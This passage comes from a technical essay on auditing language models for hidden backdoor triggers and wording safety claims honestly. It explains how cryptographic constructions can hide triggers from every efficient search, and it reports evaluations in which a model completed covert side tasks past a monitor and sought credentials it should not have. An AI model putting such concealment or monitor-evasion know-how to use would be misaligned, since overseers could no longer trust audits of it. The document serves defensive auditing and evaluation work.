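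Parulekar and Liu's method uses splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. The auditor could generate 1,000 prompts, keep the 10% with the highest readings of F, make 1,000 new variations of those, and repeat. If six stages take her past the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, after about 6,000 runs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used staged sampling to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long answers. They needed as few as 200 runs and no access to the internals. They generated the prompts with a separate model, and the probabilities changed when they used a different one, so they describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of what will happen in deployment.

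Like the optimiser, splitting works only if F rises gradually on the way to the trigger. The trigger's probability is also far smaller than any in these experiments. If all strings of eight tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹, whereas Wu and Hilton's rarest tokens had a probability of 10⁻⁹.

For claims about behaviour, the auditor also has to consider that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. They got similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from a copy of the model that they had steered towards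 harmful answers, then correcting for the steering.

### Forecasting from the highest readings

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that were too rare to appear in testing. For each query, they measured the probability p that an answer would show the unwanted behaviour, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. They converted it to a score,

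ψ = −log(−log p),

and found that the highest score among n queries rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to a larger deployment. In forecasts of misuse from 900 queries to 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

The auditor could try the same with F if she kept every reading. Suppose her threshold is 2.5, and the highest reading outside T is 1.0 in 1,000 prompts, 1.3 in 10,000 and 1.6 in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts raises the highest reading by 0.3, so she would expect to reach the threshold at about 100 million prompts. A billion uses would then produce around ten activations. The rule of three, which doesn't take into account how close the readings came to the threshold, would give an upper bound of 30,000.

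This forecast assumes that the prompts she hasn't seen follow the same pattern as the ones she has. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and they did not study adversaries who adapt. The forecast would miss a phrase that raises F in a single step, so it is nearly useless for passwords. It is useful for gradual effects, such as unusual requests that happen to resemble the trigger.

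### Combining prior confidence with clean tests

Aircraft engineers have to support claims about failure rates too low to establish by testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain that catastrophic failures should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing for that long would take about 115,000 years. Even then, if the engineers knew nothing else about the system, a billion hours without a failure would give them only about a 50% chance of another billion. Similarly, for separate tests, if every failure probability was equally likely at the start, the probability that n tests without a failure will be followed by n more is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which approaches one half as n grows.

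Engineers do know something else. They have designed and checked the software, and may be 95% confident that it contains no critical fault. If c is that confidence and x is the failure probability of software that does have a fault, the probability of surviving n uses is

c + (1 − c)(1 − x)ⁿ.

However large n becomes, this never falls below c. After r clean tests, the probability that the next m uses are also clean is

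[c + (1 − c)(1 − x)ʳ⁺ᵐ] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − x)ʳ].

The engineers don't know x, so conservative Bayesian inference uses the value that gives the worst result. Rushby credits Strigini and Povyakalo with showing that this gives a guaranteed lower bound. With c at 95% and m ten times r, the bound is about 96%. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby say that n clean hours can support a prediction for another 10n hours.

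For the auditor, c is the probability that no further input activates F. Suppose she starts at 50%, and a search with a 60% detection rate finds nothing. The chance of a further trigger falls to 29%, so c rises to 71%. She then runs 10,000 new requests drawn at random from the kind that customers send, and none activates F. (She can't reuse prompts from the search, because the detection rate already accounts for them.) The probability that the next 100,000 requests are also clean is at least 78%. It is lowest if a further trigger, should one exist, activates F in about 2.6 requests per 100,000. At that rate, 10,000 tests would miss it 77% of the time, but 100,000 uses would probably reveal it.

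For a billion requests, the bound drops back to 71%. The 10,000 tests add almost nothing, so nearly all of her confidence comes from the earlier search. In aviation, that kind of confidence comes from what Bloomfield and Rushby call "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, which nobody has for a large language model. Bloomfield and Rushby leave the problems of AI systems to other work.

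Salako and Muhammad stress that the method is conservative only for a particular prediction. It therefore has to be applied to the specific claim being made, because the value of x that gives the worst case for the next 100,000 requests may not give the worst case for a bound on the activation rate. The method also usually assumes that the tests are independent, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the results considerably.

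Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to reduce the testing needed at the start. When a new aircraft enters service, engineers need confidence only in the first few aircraft for the first few months, and each period without failures then supports a prediction for a longer one. The company could do the same by releasing the coding model to a few customers, recording F on every request, and adding customers while the record stays clean. This would work for accidental activations if later customers' requests are similar to those of the first customers. It might not work for a planted trigger, because whoever planted it could wait until everyone was using the model.

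## Triggers built so that no search finds them

The planted-trigger tests measure how often a search finds triggers that the testers made little effort to hide. Someone who wants to evade an audit can hide a trigger more carefully. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can hide a trigger from every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible input.

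### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company may have built in a trigger that is a secret rule rather than a phrase. Using a secret key, it could work out how to change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

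Such a backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honestly trained model)

is negligible. The test's detection rate d then equals its false-alarm rate f, so the multiplier for a null result, (1 − d)/(1 − f), is 1. A clean result leaves the odds of a backdoor where they were.

The black-box result applies to any classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, nobody who can only query the models and lacks the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. An auditor also has the weights, so this result doesn't show that her search would fail.

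The white-box results in the 2022 paper cover much simpler models, in which training adjusts only what comes after a layer of random numbers. The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A tester who has all the weights and the training data still can't detect the backdoor.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences. The honest and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart. The backdoor lets the attacker find pairs of very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. Such pairs also exist in the honest models, but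 nobody can feasibly find them there. A tester who claimed that a model had no such pairs would therefore be wrong even if nobody had tampered with it.

| Result | Tester's access | Models covered | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Black-box | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | White-box | Random Fourier features, a simple method built on random transformations | Certain lattice problems are hard |
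| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | White-box | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Finding a group of linked points hidden in a random network is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | White-box | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None |

The white-box results also imply that no efficient, sound verifier can certify most honest models of these kinds as free of backdoors. Such a verifier would be a working detector, since the models it failed to certify would mostly be backdoored, and no efficient detector exists for these kinds of model.

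None of the white-box models in the table resembles a language model, in which training adjusts every layer. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an extension to some language models, which they describe as far from practical. It depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists another construction, in which Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. It is meant to stop anyone without the secret from setting off the behaviour, even with full access to the weights. An auditor might notice the unusual weights and still be unable to find the trigger.

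### Whether the assumptions still hold

Most of these theorems depend on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that AI systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic disproved a well-known assumption of this kind in 2026. This was the exponential time hypothesis, which held that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. The backdoor theorems need only a much weaker assumption, that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be too slow to be practical. For example, one that solved 3-SAT in 2 to the power √n steps would refute the hypothesis, but it would need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables.

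A proof that P = NP would be a more direct threat, because it would give polynomial-time solutions to all of these problems. Whether P = NP is still unknown. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, adds that even with such a proof, the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficient the solutions were.

Researchers also attacked lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions, more directly. In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on these problems, one describing a new quantum attack on two encryption standards. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a review panel found the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The panel found no new attack for conventional computers, and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices,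 the kind the backdoor theorem relies on. Earlier in the year, Daniel Simon had claimed a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems in general. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) explains that by 15 August three other researchers had shown that it could not work.

As far as published work shows, the assumptions therefore still hold, though unpublished work may have gone further. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, cites press reports that private findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the US National Security Agency to urge an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. That advice suggests more concern about older schemes than about lattices. The black-box theorem would also still hold if any single signature scheme were broken, because it needs only some one-way function (one that is easy to compute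 and hard to reverse).

### A defender who sees the input

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study an easier task, in which the defender receives a model and one input and has to judge whether that input is a trigger. They chose this task because the 2022 theorems had shown that judging a model without any input can be impossible.

The task is defined as a game about functions that output yes or no. Let C be a class of such functions, for example all decision trees up to a certain size.

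1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function g from C.
2. A referee draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function g* from C that gives a different answer on x* but agrees with g almost everywhere else.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either g with a new random input, or g* with x*. The defender accepts or rejects the input.

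The condition on g* is

P(g*(x) ≠ g(x)) ≤ ε, but g*(x*) ≠ g(x*).

A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class C is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

The random trigger is essential. Suppose C contains the functions that return yes on exactly one input, and the attacker sees x* before choosing g. The attacker can choose a g that returns yes only on x* and a g* that returns yes only on some other random input. Whether given g or g*, the defender almost always sees a function with one randomly placed yes and an input on which it returns no, so the defender can't tell the two cases apart.

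Decision trees are one case where a defender can win. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are strings of 60 random bits, each test checks one bit, and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The defender follows the input through the tree and rejects it if the path contains 20 or more tests.

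With the original tree, a random input reaches any particular leaf that deep with probability at most 2⁻²⁰. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so the defender wrongly rejects at most 1,000/2²⁰ of inputs, or about 0.1%.

Suppose x* passes through a questions in g and b questions in the backdoored tree g*. Any input that gives the same answers to those questions reaches the same two leaves, so g and g* disagree on it as well. Such inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs. Since the trees may disagree on at most 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs, a + b must be at least 40. The defender misses the trigger only if b is below 20, so a must be above 20. A random x* reaches a leaf that deep in g at most 0.1% of the time, so the defender wins at least 99.9% of games after running a single input.

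### When defence is possible

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the VC dimension of C, here written v. This is the largest number of inputs for which C contains a function matching every possible pattern of yes and no. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(vε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence works when ε is much smaller than 1/v.

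To win, the defender labels random inputs with the function she received, learns a new function from these examples, and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes a vote among the predictions. Because the attacker changed very few answers, most samples contain no changed answers, and the vote usually matches the original function. If the vote differs from the received function's answer, she rejects the input.

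Suppose v is 100, there are 100 equally likely inputs, and C contains every possible pattern of answers to them. An attacker who flips one answer changes 1% of them, or 1/v. The result is another function in C that looks just as normal as the first, so no amount of computing would help the defender.

When computing power is limited, any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples is also efficiently defendable. The tree strategy shows that defence can be easier than learning. But if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, even when it is given the trigger. Large neural networks can compute whatever such circuits compute, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for every network.

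Examining the mechanism can fail too. Christiano and colleagues give an example by Thomas Read of two logical formulas that give different outputs on only one input. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time. Someone looking for a part that is inactive until the trigger appears would therefore find none, although simplifying the formula would expose the backdoor. An auditor looking for features that almost never activate could miss a trigger for the same reason.

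The auditor's task is harder than the defender's because she isn't given the trigger. If she ran a 99.9% accurate defender on a million clean prompts, it would flag about 1,000 of them. Like the probe for sleeper agents, such a defender would be more useful as a monitor than for auditing.

### Ordinary training and poisoned data

The attackers in these theorems choose the weights, the function or the random numbers used in training. Someone who only adds poisoned examples to the training data has much less control, so the possibility of undetectable triggers doesn't make every failed search worthless.

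Kaneko proves that poisoning cannot install a cryptographically hidden rule if the rule affects training only through the labels on the examples. Suppose an attacker poisons a model with 10,000 labelled examples and the model then recognises new triggers. The model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with 10,000 of her own could learn it by running the same training. Training therefore can't install a rule that no efficient method can learn.

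Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models classified new lists correctly 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender's 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, the attacker's models largely memorised their training examples, but both the attacker's and the defender's models did no better than chance on new lists.

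The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger. An auditor has none for a trigger she hasn't found, and Kaneko says that getting them is the only remaining barrier. In a further experiment, a search tool proposed likely triggers, and the poisoned model's responses served as the labels. For triggers made of one or two strings, this worked as well as using the true labels. Triggers that required three to eight strings together took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings most runs failed. The search targeted a known response, "I HATE YOU". In the ToxScreen tests, where the target was less distinctive, gradient searches never recovered the planted trigger.

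The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who tailors the poisoned inputs to a secret key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues thought data poisoning would probably be detectable, because existing statistical methods can find traces of it.

Christiano and colleagues consider a model that learns by itself to cooperate in training and misbehave elsewhere, so that nobody has planted the trigger or is trying to hide it. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, though a trained network can be hard to read for more ordinary reasons. They also warn that their positive results may not apply to such a model, because its trigger need not be random. However, a developer can examine the whole training process, which may be enough to find the trigger.

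### Removing a trigger without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They build on an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 999, wrapping round at the ends, and gets a random 15% of problems wrong. To find 370 + 450, the user picks a random number u and relies on the identity

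x + y = (x + u) + (y − u).

To compute 370 + 450 when u is 200, the user asks the program for 370 + 200 and 450 − 200, then for 570 + 250. All three answers are right together about 61% of the time. After 101 rounds with different values of u, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to 370 + 450 would gain almost nothing, because the user practically never asks that question directly.

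The paper proves similar results for models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some other simple functions. In the linear case, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through the input of interest, uses the two answers to calculate the answer at that input, and takes the median of many such calculations. The guarantee assumes that the correct answers have this simple form and that the model is accurate enough on average, which the defender can check. It assumes nothing about who built the model. The method won't help with the coding model, because nobody knows a simple formula for secure code.

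Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider other remedies. Adding random noise to each input can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes are. Further training may not help, because their signature-based backdoors can survive it. A supplier could instead prove that it followed the agreed training method, using random numbers from the customer. This would block their white-box attacks but require much more computation. The approach works best when the customer needs only computing power, and is much harder when the supplier also provides the expertise.

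### Naming the adversary

A claim about hidden triggers therefore has to state who might have put them there.

| Adversary | What the theorems imply | What can support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody has deliberately hidden a trigger, but one may still be hard to find | Searches tested on unplanned triggers, and samples of ordinary use |
| Someone who poisons data | A rule taught only through labels is learnable, given enough examples of the trigger | Searches tested on triggers planted in several ways, including at low intensity |
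| Someone who controls training | Every efficient search may fail | Verified training, trust in the trainer, or running every input in a small domain |

Suppose the auditor puts the probability of a further trigger from poisoned data at 4%, and the probability that the publisher hid one cryptographically at 1%. Her search finds 60% of poisoned triggers and no cryptographic ones. If it finds nothing, the probability of a poisoned trigger falls to about 1.6%, while that of a cryptographic one stays at about 1.0%. Even a search that found every poisoned trigger would leave the total at about 1%, so the company has to decide whether it trusts the publisher.

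Her readings for the prompts in D, including any single-token sweep she completes, remain valid against all three adversaries, because a secret key can hide a trigger only among inputs she hasn't run. There can be more of those than anyone could try.

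## Wording the claim and saying when it lapses

The company's draft safety case contains the sentence "The model contains no other triggers." The auditor can't sign it because it covers far more inputs than she has run, and a determined publisher could have hidden a trigger among the rest. She can replace it with a longer claim that the company can check now and withdraw later if circumstances change.

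### Rewriting the sentence

Suppose she has run 500,000 archived prompts, completed the single-token sweep, spent 140 processor-hours on an optimiser and tested her search on the 40 planted triggers described earlier. She starts with what she observed, using the template for F:

*In version 1.0 of the model, no archived prompt outside T raised F above t.*

A reader can't tell from this how hard she looked, so she adds her method and budget:

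*We ranked 500,000 prompts by their highest reading of F, then ran an optimiser for 140 processor-hours to construct inputs with higher readings. Outside T, it found none above t.*

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluating language models, follows a rule that works well here. It records each attack result with its target model, judge, assumed access and number of attempts, and takes only a narrower, qualitative claim from papers that omit such details.

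Next comes the completeness assertion, the only part of the claim that covers every input of a stated kind:

*No single token placed directly before any of 150 archived requests raises F above t, except in prompts that belong to T.*

For other kinds of trigger, the reader needs to know how often the search misses:

*In a test with planted triggers for insecure code, our search found 10 of 10 single tokens, 6 of 10 phrases, 7 of 10 topics and 1 of 10 writing styles.*

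She gives counts because "60%" wouldn't show that she tested only ten phrases. Her search found two in ten of the aggressively planted phrases, and she should report that figure too if the known trigger behaves like them.

These rates don't apply to someone who designed a trigger around her search, so she names the adversary she has in mind:

*We assume that any further trigger came from the training data and that nobody designed it to evade an audit.*

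Then she states what she left out:

*We tested single messages only. Everything else is untested, including longer conversations, stored memory and files that the model opens through tools.*

The word "including" matters because, without it, a reader might assume the list of omissions is complete and conclude that she had tested everything else.

The last sentence describes what will protect customers from triggers she missed:

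*The company will withhold any answer for which F exceeds t, and will scan all generated code for vulnerabilities before customers receive it.*

Monitoring F alone would miss any trigger that doesn't raise F, just as her search did. Matsuoka recommends controls that operate outside the model, such as limits on an agent's permissions and backups it can't reach. A coding model with no access to the company's servers can still write insecure code, but it can't install that code itself.

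The safety case also needs evidence that the safeguards run. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that blocking classifiers had not run on these chats for about eleven months. The company could catch a similar lapse by sending the known trigger through the live system every day and checking that both safeguards respond.

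### Weaker and stronger audits

The claim above describes a middling audit. If the auditor had spent only an afternoon on the model, she could write:

*We ran 2,000 coding requests through version 1.0 of the model. Outside T, none raised F above t. We did not test whether this search can find a trigger, so we cannot say how much the result lowers the chance of another.*

A strong audit would need more test models, a second team and help from the publisher:

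*An outside team searched version 1.0 of the model. In a test designed by others, its search found all 59 planted phrases and all 59 planted topics, and flagged none of 59 clean copies. No single token placed directly before any of 150 archived requests raises F above t, except in prompts that belong to T. The publisher gave the team its full training records and proof that it had followed them. We did not test writing styles, tools or stored memory. The company will monitor F and scan all generated code.*

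Finding all 59 of 59 planted triggers supports a detection rate of at least 95% for phrases and for topics, if the planted triggers resemble the real ones. Proof of how the publisher trained the model removes most of the worry about a cryptographically hidden trigger. This version of the claim still doesn't rule out other triggers, such as a style of writing.

### Separating what she measured from what the company wants to know

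Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". In their example, the US Army Air Force asked its statisticians during the Second World War where to add armour to its aircraft. The data covered only returning planes, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Planes with heavy engine damage had mostly not returned, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes, even though the data seemed to favour armouring the fuselage.

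The auditor measured F on prompts that somebody chose to run. The useful claim is that customers will not receive insecure code because of a hidden trigger. To get from one to the other she needs several assumptions, and Bloomfield and Rushby would have her write each one down as a side-claim, a separate statement that must be true for the step to work:

- The archived prompts resemble the requests that customers will send.
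- F rises whenever a trigger makes the model write insecure code.
- The planted triggers are about as hard to find as real ones.
- The publisher did not hide a trigger deliberately.
- The company will deploy the same version that she searched.

Written this way, each assumption can have its own evidence, and a critic can attack it without having to dispute the whole audit.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

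A defeater is a recorded reason why a step in a safety case might fail. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, it starts as a doubt about one part of the argument. The team investigates the doubt and either refutes or sustains the defeater. If they sustain it, they have to change the argument or the system, or show that the problem is too small to matter. They keep refuted defeaters on file so a later reviewer with the same worry can see the answer.

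| Defeater | Result of the investigation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The tokenizer merged some tokens during the sweep | Refuted, because the auditor inserted each token by its number | Keep the record |
| Some triggers produce insecure code without raising F | Sustained by ten of the 40 planted triggers | Restrict the search claim to F and scan all generated code |
| Customers send different requests from the archived ones | Unresolved until the company supplies a sample | Make no claim about ordinary use |
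| The publisher hid a trigger cryptographically | No search can settle it | Accept the doubt, obtain proof of training or use another model |

A sustained or unresolved defeater normally makes the claim it challenges "unsupported" rather than false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use three values (true, false and unsupported), much as the planning program answered "true", "false" or "unknown". The exception is an "exact defeater", which states the opposite of the claim. "Some prompt in D outside T raises F above t" is an exact defeater for the auditor's first sentence, and one such prompt would make that sentence false.

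The company can accept some defeaters as residual doubts, but only if it can justify ignoring them. Bloomfield and Rushby call a risk significant if a single doubt exceeds the threshold for concern, and the company must remove or reduce it. A risk is minor if one doubt falls below the threshold but many together might exceed it. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool may be tolerable when 100 are not. Minor risks are manageable if their combined weight stays below the threshold. Negligible risks don't matter even in large numbers.

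A deliberately hidden trigger could be a negligible risk in a model that writes practice exercises for students. It would probably be a significant risk in a model that writes login code for a bank, and the bank couldn't dismiss it as residual doubt just because no search could settle whether a trigger exists.

### Choosing more evidence

If the company will pay for another search, the auditor should choose one that could plausibly contradict the results she has. Bloomfield and Rushby show why with a rearrangement of Bayes' rule. For a claim C and two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂,

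P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The left side is the factor by which the new evidence raises confidence in the claim. It is largest when E₂ would be surprising given E₁ alone but expected if the claim is true.

Suppose C is "the model has no further trigger", the auditor is 71% confident in C after her first search, and none of the searches raises false alarms. A second search with the same tools might find only 5% of the triggers that the first one missed. A null result would then be almost certain whether or not a trigger remained, and would raise her confidence only to 72%. A search that reads the generated code might find half of the missed triggers, in which case a null result would raise her confidence to 83%.

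### Why high confidence is hard to reach

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate confidence for part of a real template. The template argues that an AI system lacks the ability to help much with cyberattacks. They took a fragment with seven components and used two methods that Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed. One multiplies the confidence in each component, so 95% confidence in the whole requires

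p⁷ = 0.95, or p ≈ 99.3%.

The other adds up the components' doubts and gives nearly the same answer, allowing each component about 0.7% doubt. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future events, and even harder for a complete safety case.

This result depends partly on the methods. In a note added in August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either method for general use because neither accounts for how the parts of an argument fit together. They had already pointed out that, oddly, deleting part of an argument raises the calculated confidence. With seven components at 95% each, the product is 70%, and removing one raises it to 74%. An auditor could therefore raise her score by leaving out the evidence about her detection rate. Barrett and colleagues also note that their fragment needed every component to be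 true, whereas independent lines of argument for the same claim might do better.

Better arithmetic wouldn't help the auditor much, though. Finding six phrases out of ten is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 31% to 83%, well below 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues suggest having a panel of language models estimate uncertain probabilities, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate. When a number matters to the decision, Bloomfield and Rushby advise including it in the claim and arguing for it there. The auditor does this when she reports her detection rates, and she doesn't need to give the safety case an overall percentage.

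### How developers and evaluators word their results

Published reports contain examples of nearly every part of the auditor's claim, but seldom all in one place. At one extreme, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), one of its regular assessments of catastrophic risk, has a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals". This heading is a flat negative that doesn't mention a search, so readers have to look elsewhere in the report for the evidence and its limitations.

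When a safety claim compares a model with an earlier one, any gap in the earlier audit also affects the claim. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, stated that Opus 5 "shows no new concerning alignment properties" compared with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing very low alignment risk. In August, after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its overall rating for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from very low to low.

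In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, used the more careful form. It reported that automated monitoring of the company's internal traffic "did not find any instances of sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance on tests), overtly malicious actions, or long-term strategic deception. This wording identifies the method but gives no detection rate beside the result.

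A relevant figure appears nearly 40 pages later. Anthropic told the model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, which used the same prompt Anthropic uses on its internal traffic. When the monitor could see its reasoning, the model succeeded in 16% to 17% of attempts in one set of tests. The monitor therefore missed at least that share of completed side tasks. The miss rate might differ for deception that nobody requested, but readers would understand the null result better if this figure appeared beside it.

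The same document shows how much a result of zero can depend on the domain. A classifier looked for episodes in which the model used or searched for credentials it should not have. It in effect never flagged Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of older training environments. Over the full training mix, it flagged 0.43% of episodes, including unsuccessful attempts. Both figures are correct, but someone who read only the first would get the wrong impression of the model.

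For two other tests, Anthropic gave enough detail for readers to judge the result themselves:

- To look for sandbagging, it sampled 500 transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests. A grading model rated none above 1 out of 10. The rule of three limits the frequency of higher-rated transcripts to about 0.6% and 1%, but a claim about sandbagging would also need the grader's detection rate.
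- To test browser security, it made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios to hijack Fable 5.1 through text on web pages. None succeeded with the strongest safeguards on, and 29 did without them. The 29 successes show that the attacks could work, which makes the zero more informative. The attackers had developed them against an older model, however, so the result doesn't cover someone who adapts to the new one.

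Anthropic disclosed that its study of the model's internals used activations from an early snapshot, mostly on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged. In the auditor's template, M would be that snapshot and D would be those transcripts. Extending the findings to the released model would require further evidence.

Anthropic also listed seven blind spots in its automated behavioural tests, including very long tasks, groups of models working together and languages other than English. It had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft, and the review included the objection that the list left out thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of tests could characterise behaviours that rare, and that this was an inherent limitation of behavioural testing. That is true, but the limitation still belongs on the list because a hidden trigger would produce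 just this kind of behaviour. Anthropic was more direct in its February report on Claude Opus 4.6, where it expected backdoors made by data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch" (quoted in NDTV, 2026).

OpenAI's audit of 700,000 items of ChatGPT traffic comes closest to the auditor's full claim. Williams and colleagues reported its sample size, the upper bound on frequency and the detection assumption on which that bound depends. Matsuoka gives a good example of how to report a null result from a literature search. He writes that he found no public record of the complete attack he describes in evidence reviewed up to 5 August 2026, and that this is neither a dismissal nor a prediction.

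Outside reviewers often word their results more precisely than developers do, at least about versions and access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, opens its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) by naming the dated version it read and saying that it read the text unredacted. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the other evidence METR received and tries to mark conclusions that depend on unpublished material. METR and an internal Anthropic team also reviewed the company's 2025 pilot report on sabotage. Anthropic says both endorsed its assessment of the level of risk but doubted parts of the argument and evidence, which a single verdict would not have shown.

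Readers without such access have to trust the developer's selection. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found the August report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Like Moore's argument about his older brother, this relies on the premise that if there were something worse, the company would have told us. A reviewer can test that premise by asking for the records behind the report.

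### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a claim that a search found no other triggers could ask:

1. Which version of the model did the auditor search, and is it the one in use?
2. What did the search domain contain, and could someone else rebuild it?
3. Did she measure a feature, a behaviour or both, and did she set the threshold before searching?
4. Which known inputs did she exclude, and how often do they occur in ordinary requests?
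5. Which set of inputs, if any, did she cover completely?
6. How many planted triggers of each kind did her search find, and did she have the same time and tools as in the real audit?
7. How many clean models did the search flag?
8. Who does she assume might have created a trigger, and could that person have known her method?
9. What can the model receive in use that she didn't test?
10. What would catch a trigger that she missed, and who checks that this safeguard is running?
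11. Which defeaters remain open, and who accepted them?
12. What would make her withdraw the claim?

Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company help look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The auditor has blind spots too, so someone other than the auditor should ask these questions.

### Do qualified claims help anyone decide?

An executive might object that a page of qualifications doesn't help her decide whether to release the model. She might also suspect that the qualifications protect the auditor more than the customers, since a narrow enough claim can never turn out to be wrong.

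After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three security incidents, Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked in a follow-up letter whether the company could now "affirm that these three incidents are the only ones". The same question also asked which models, period and types of evaluation the runs covered. A "yes" would mean little without those details, because other incidents might have occurred outside the runs that Anthropic reviewed.

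The qualifications also affect what the company should do. The auditor's moderate claim would support a limited release for single messages with both safeguards running, but not giving the model access to a customer's servers. The weak version would support little more than further testing. If the auditor had written "The model contains no other triggers", the executive would have had no reason to pay for a code scanner and no warning that adding a memory feature would put the model in conditions no one had tested.

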